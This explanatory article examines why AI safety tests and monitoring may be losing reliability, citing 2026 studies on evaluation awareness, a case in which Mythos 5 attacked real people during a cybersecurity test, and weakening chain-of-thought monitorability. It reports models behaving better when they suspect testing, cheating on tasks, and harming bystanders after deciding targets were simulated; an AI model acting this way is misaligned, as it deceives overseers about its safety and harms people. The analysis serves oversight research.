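A clean test record is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. If a developer runs 300 representative tests and sees no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. But if the model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of those tests, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 12 measure its ordinary behaviour. Twelve clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent at the same confidence level.

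The 96 per cent is the share of runs in a real test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported the result in December. But a model that considers the possibility may not believe it, and one that does may not act differently, so the 22 per cent is a worst case.

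The problem extends beyond one company. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from showing almost no awareness of tests to showing nearly as much as American models.

OpenAI researchers found that what a model believes about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognises the test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose changed the results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose changed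 them substantially in the opposite direction.

A small experiment on another model may fit OpenAI's finding, though it seems at first to contradict it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The findings may be compatible because the sentence revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

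Tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and developers can't correct for an error when they don't know its direction. The same uncertainty affects claims of progress. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could greater awareness of being tested.

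Suspicion that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

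AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. By October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened the models' internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, and it was able to resume most of its testing. These precautions protect the public from the tests, but they don't make a model behave in a test as it would elsewhere.

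### Is monitoring holding up?

Monitoring avoids part of this problem because it watches what a model does in real use. Typically one AI system reviews another's actions, written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called written reasoning a new but possibly fragile opportunity for safety, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

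Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) examined that fragility for AISI in May. Their report, *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than 20 ways oversight could weaken. In a summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI judged that existing methods largely worked well on current systems, but that newer methods were not mature enough to replace them if they failed. The outlook was worse by December, when Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

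Monitoring still catches a good deal of bad behaviour. It works best when the behaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's report on the December findings. But AISI saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

The decline matters more because the safeguards share weaknesses. Three independent safeguards that each miss 20 per cent of dangerous actions will together miss only 0.8 per cent. If a model learns one skill that defeats two of them, the combined miss rate rises to 20 per cent, which is 25 times as high. Testing relies on models not recognising tests, and some monitoring relies on them writing out their real reasoning. A model that comes to understand its situation better could weaken both at once.

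Interpretability could provide a more independent check, and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment shows how it can help when a test stops working. The fallback therefore partly depends on the science it is supposed to replace. If interpretability stalled completely, developers would also lose one of their best ways to tell whether a model behaved well only because it noticed the test.

Developers can control some of the decline in monitoring, unlike the pace of neuroscience. Experts whom AISI interviewed disagreed about whether future models will reason in internal activity that people can't read, but developers could choose not to build such models. They could also regularly measure how easy each new model is to monitor. AISI found that many of the relevant properties go untracked, so a developer could lose some of its oversight without noticing.

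But nobody has to take these steps. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices people use to manage its risks. AISI wants to develop better ones with the industry but isn't seeking to impose requirements. OpenAI doesn't believe the industry has solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Moon's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (September 2026).
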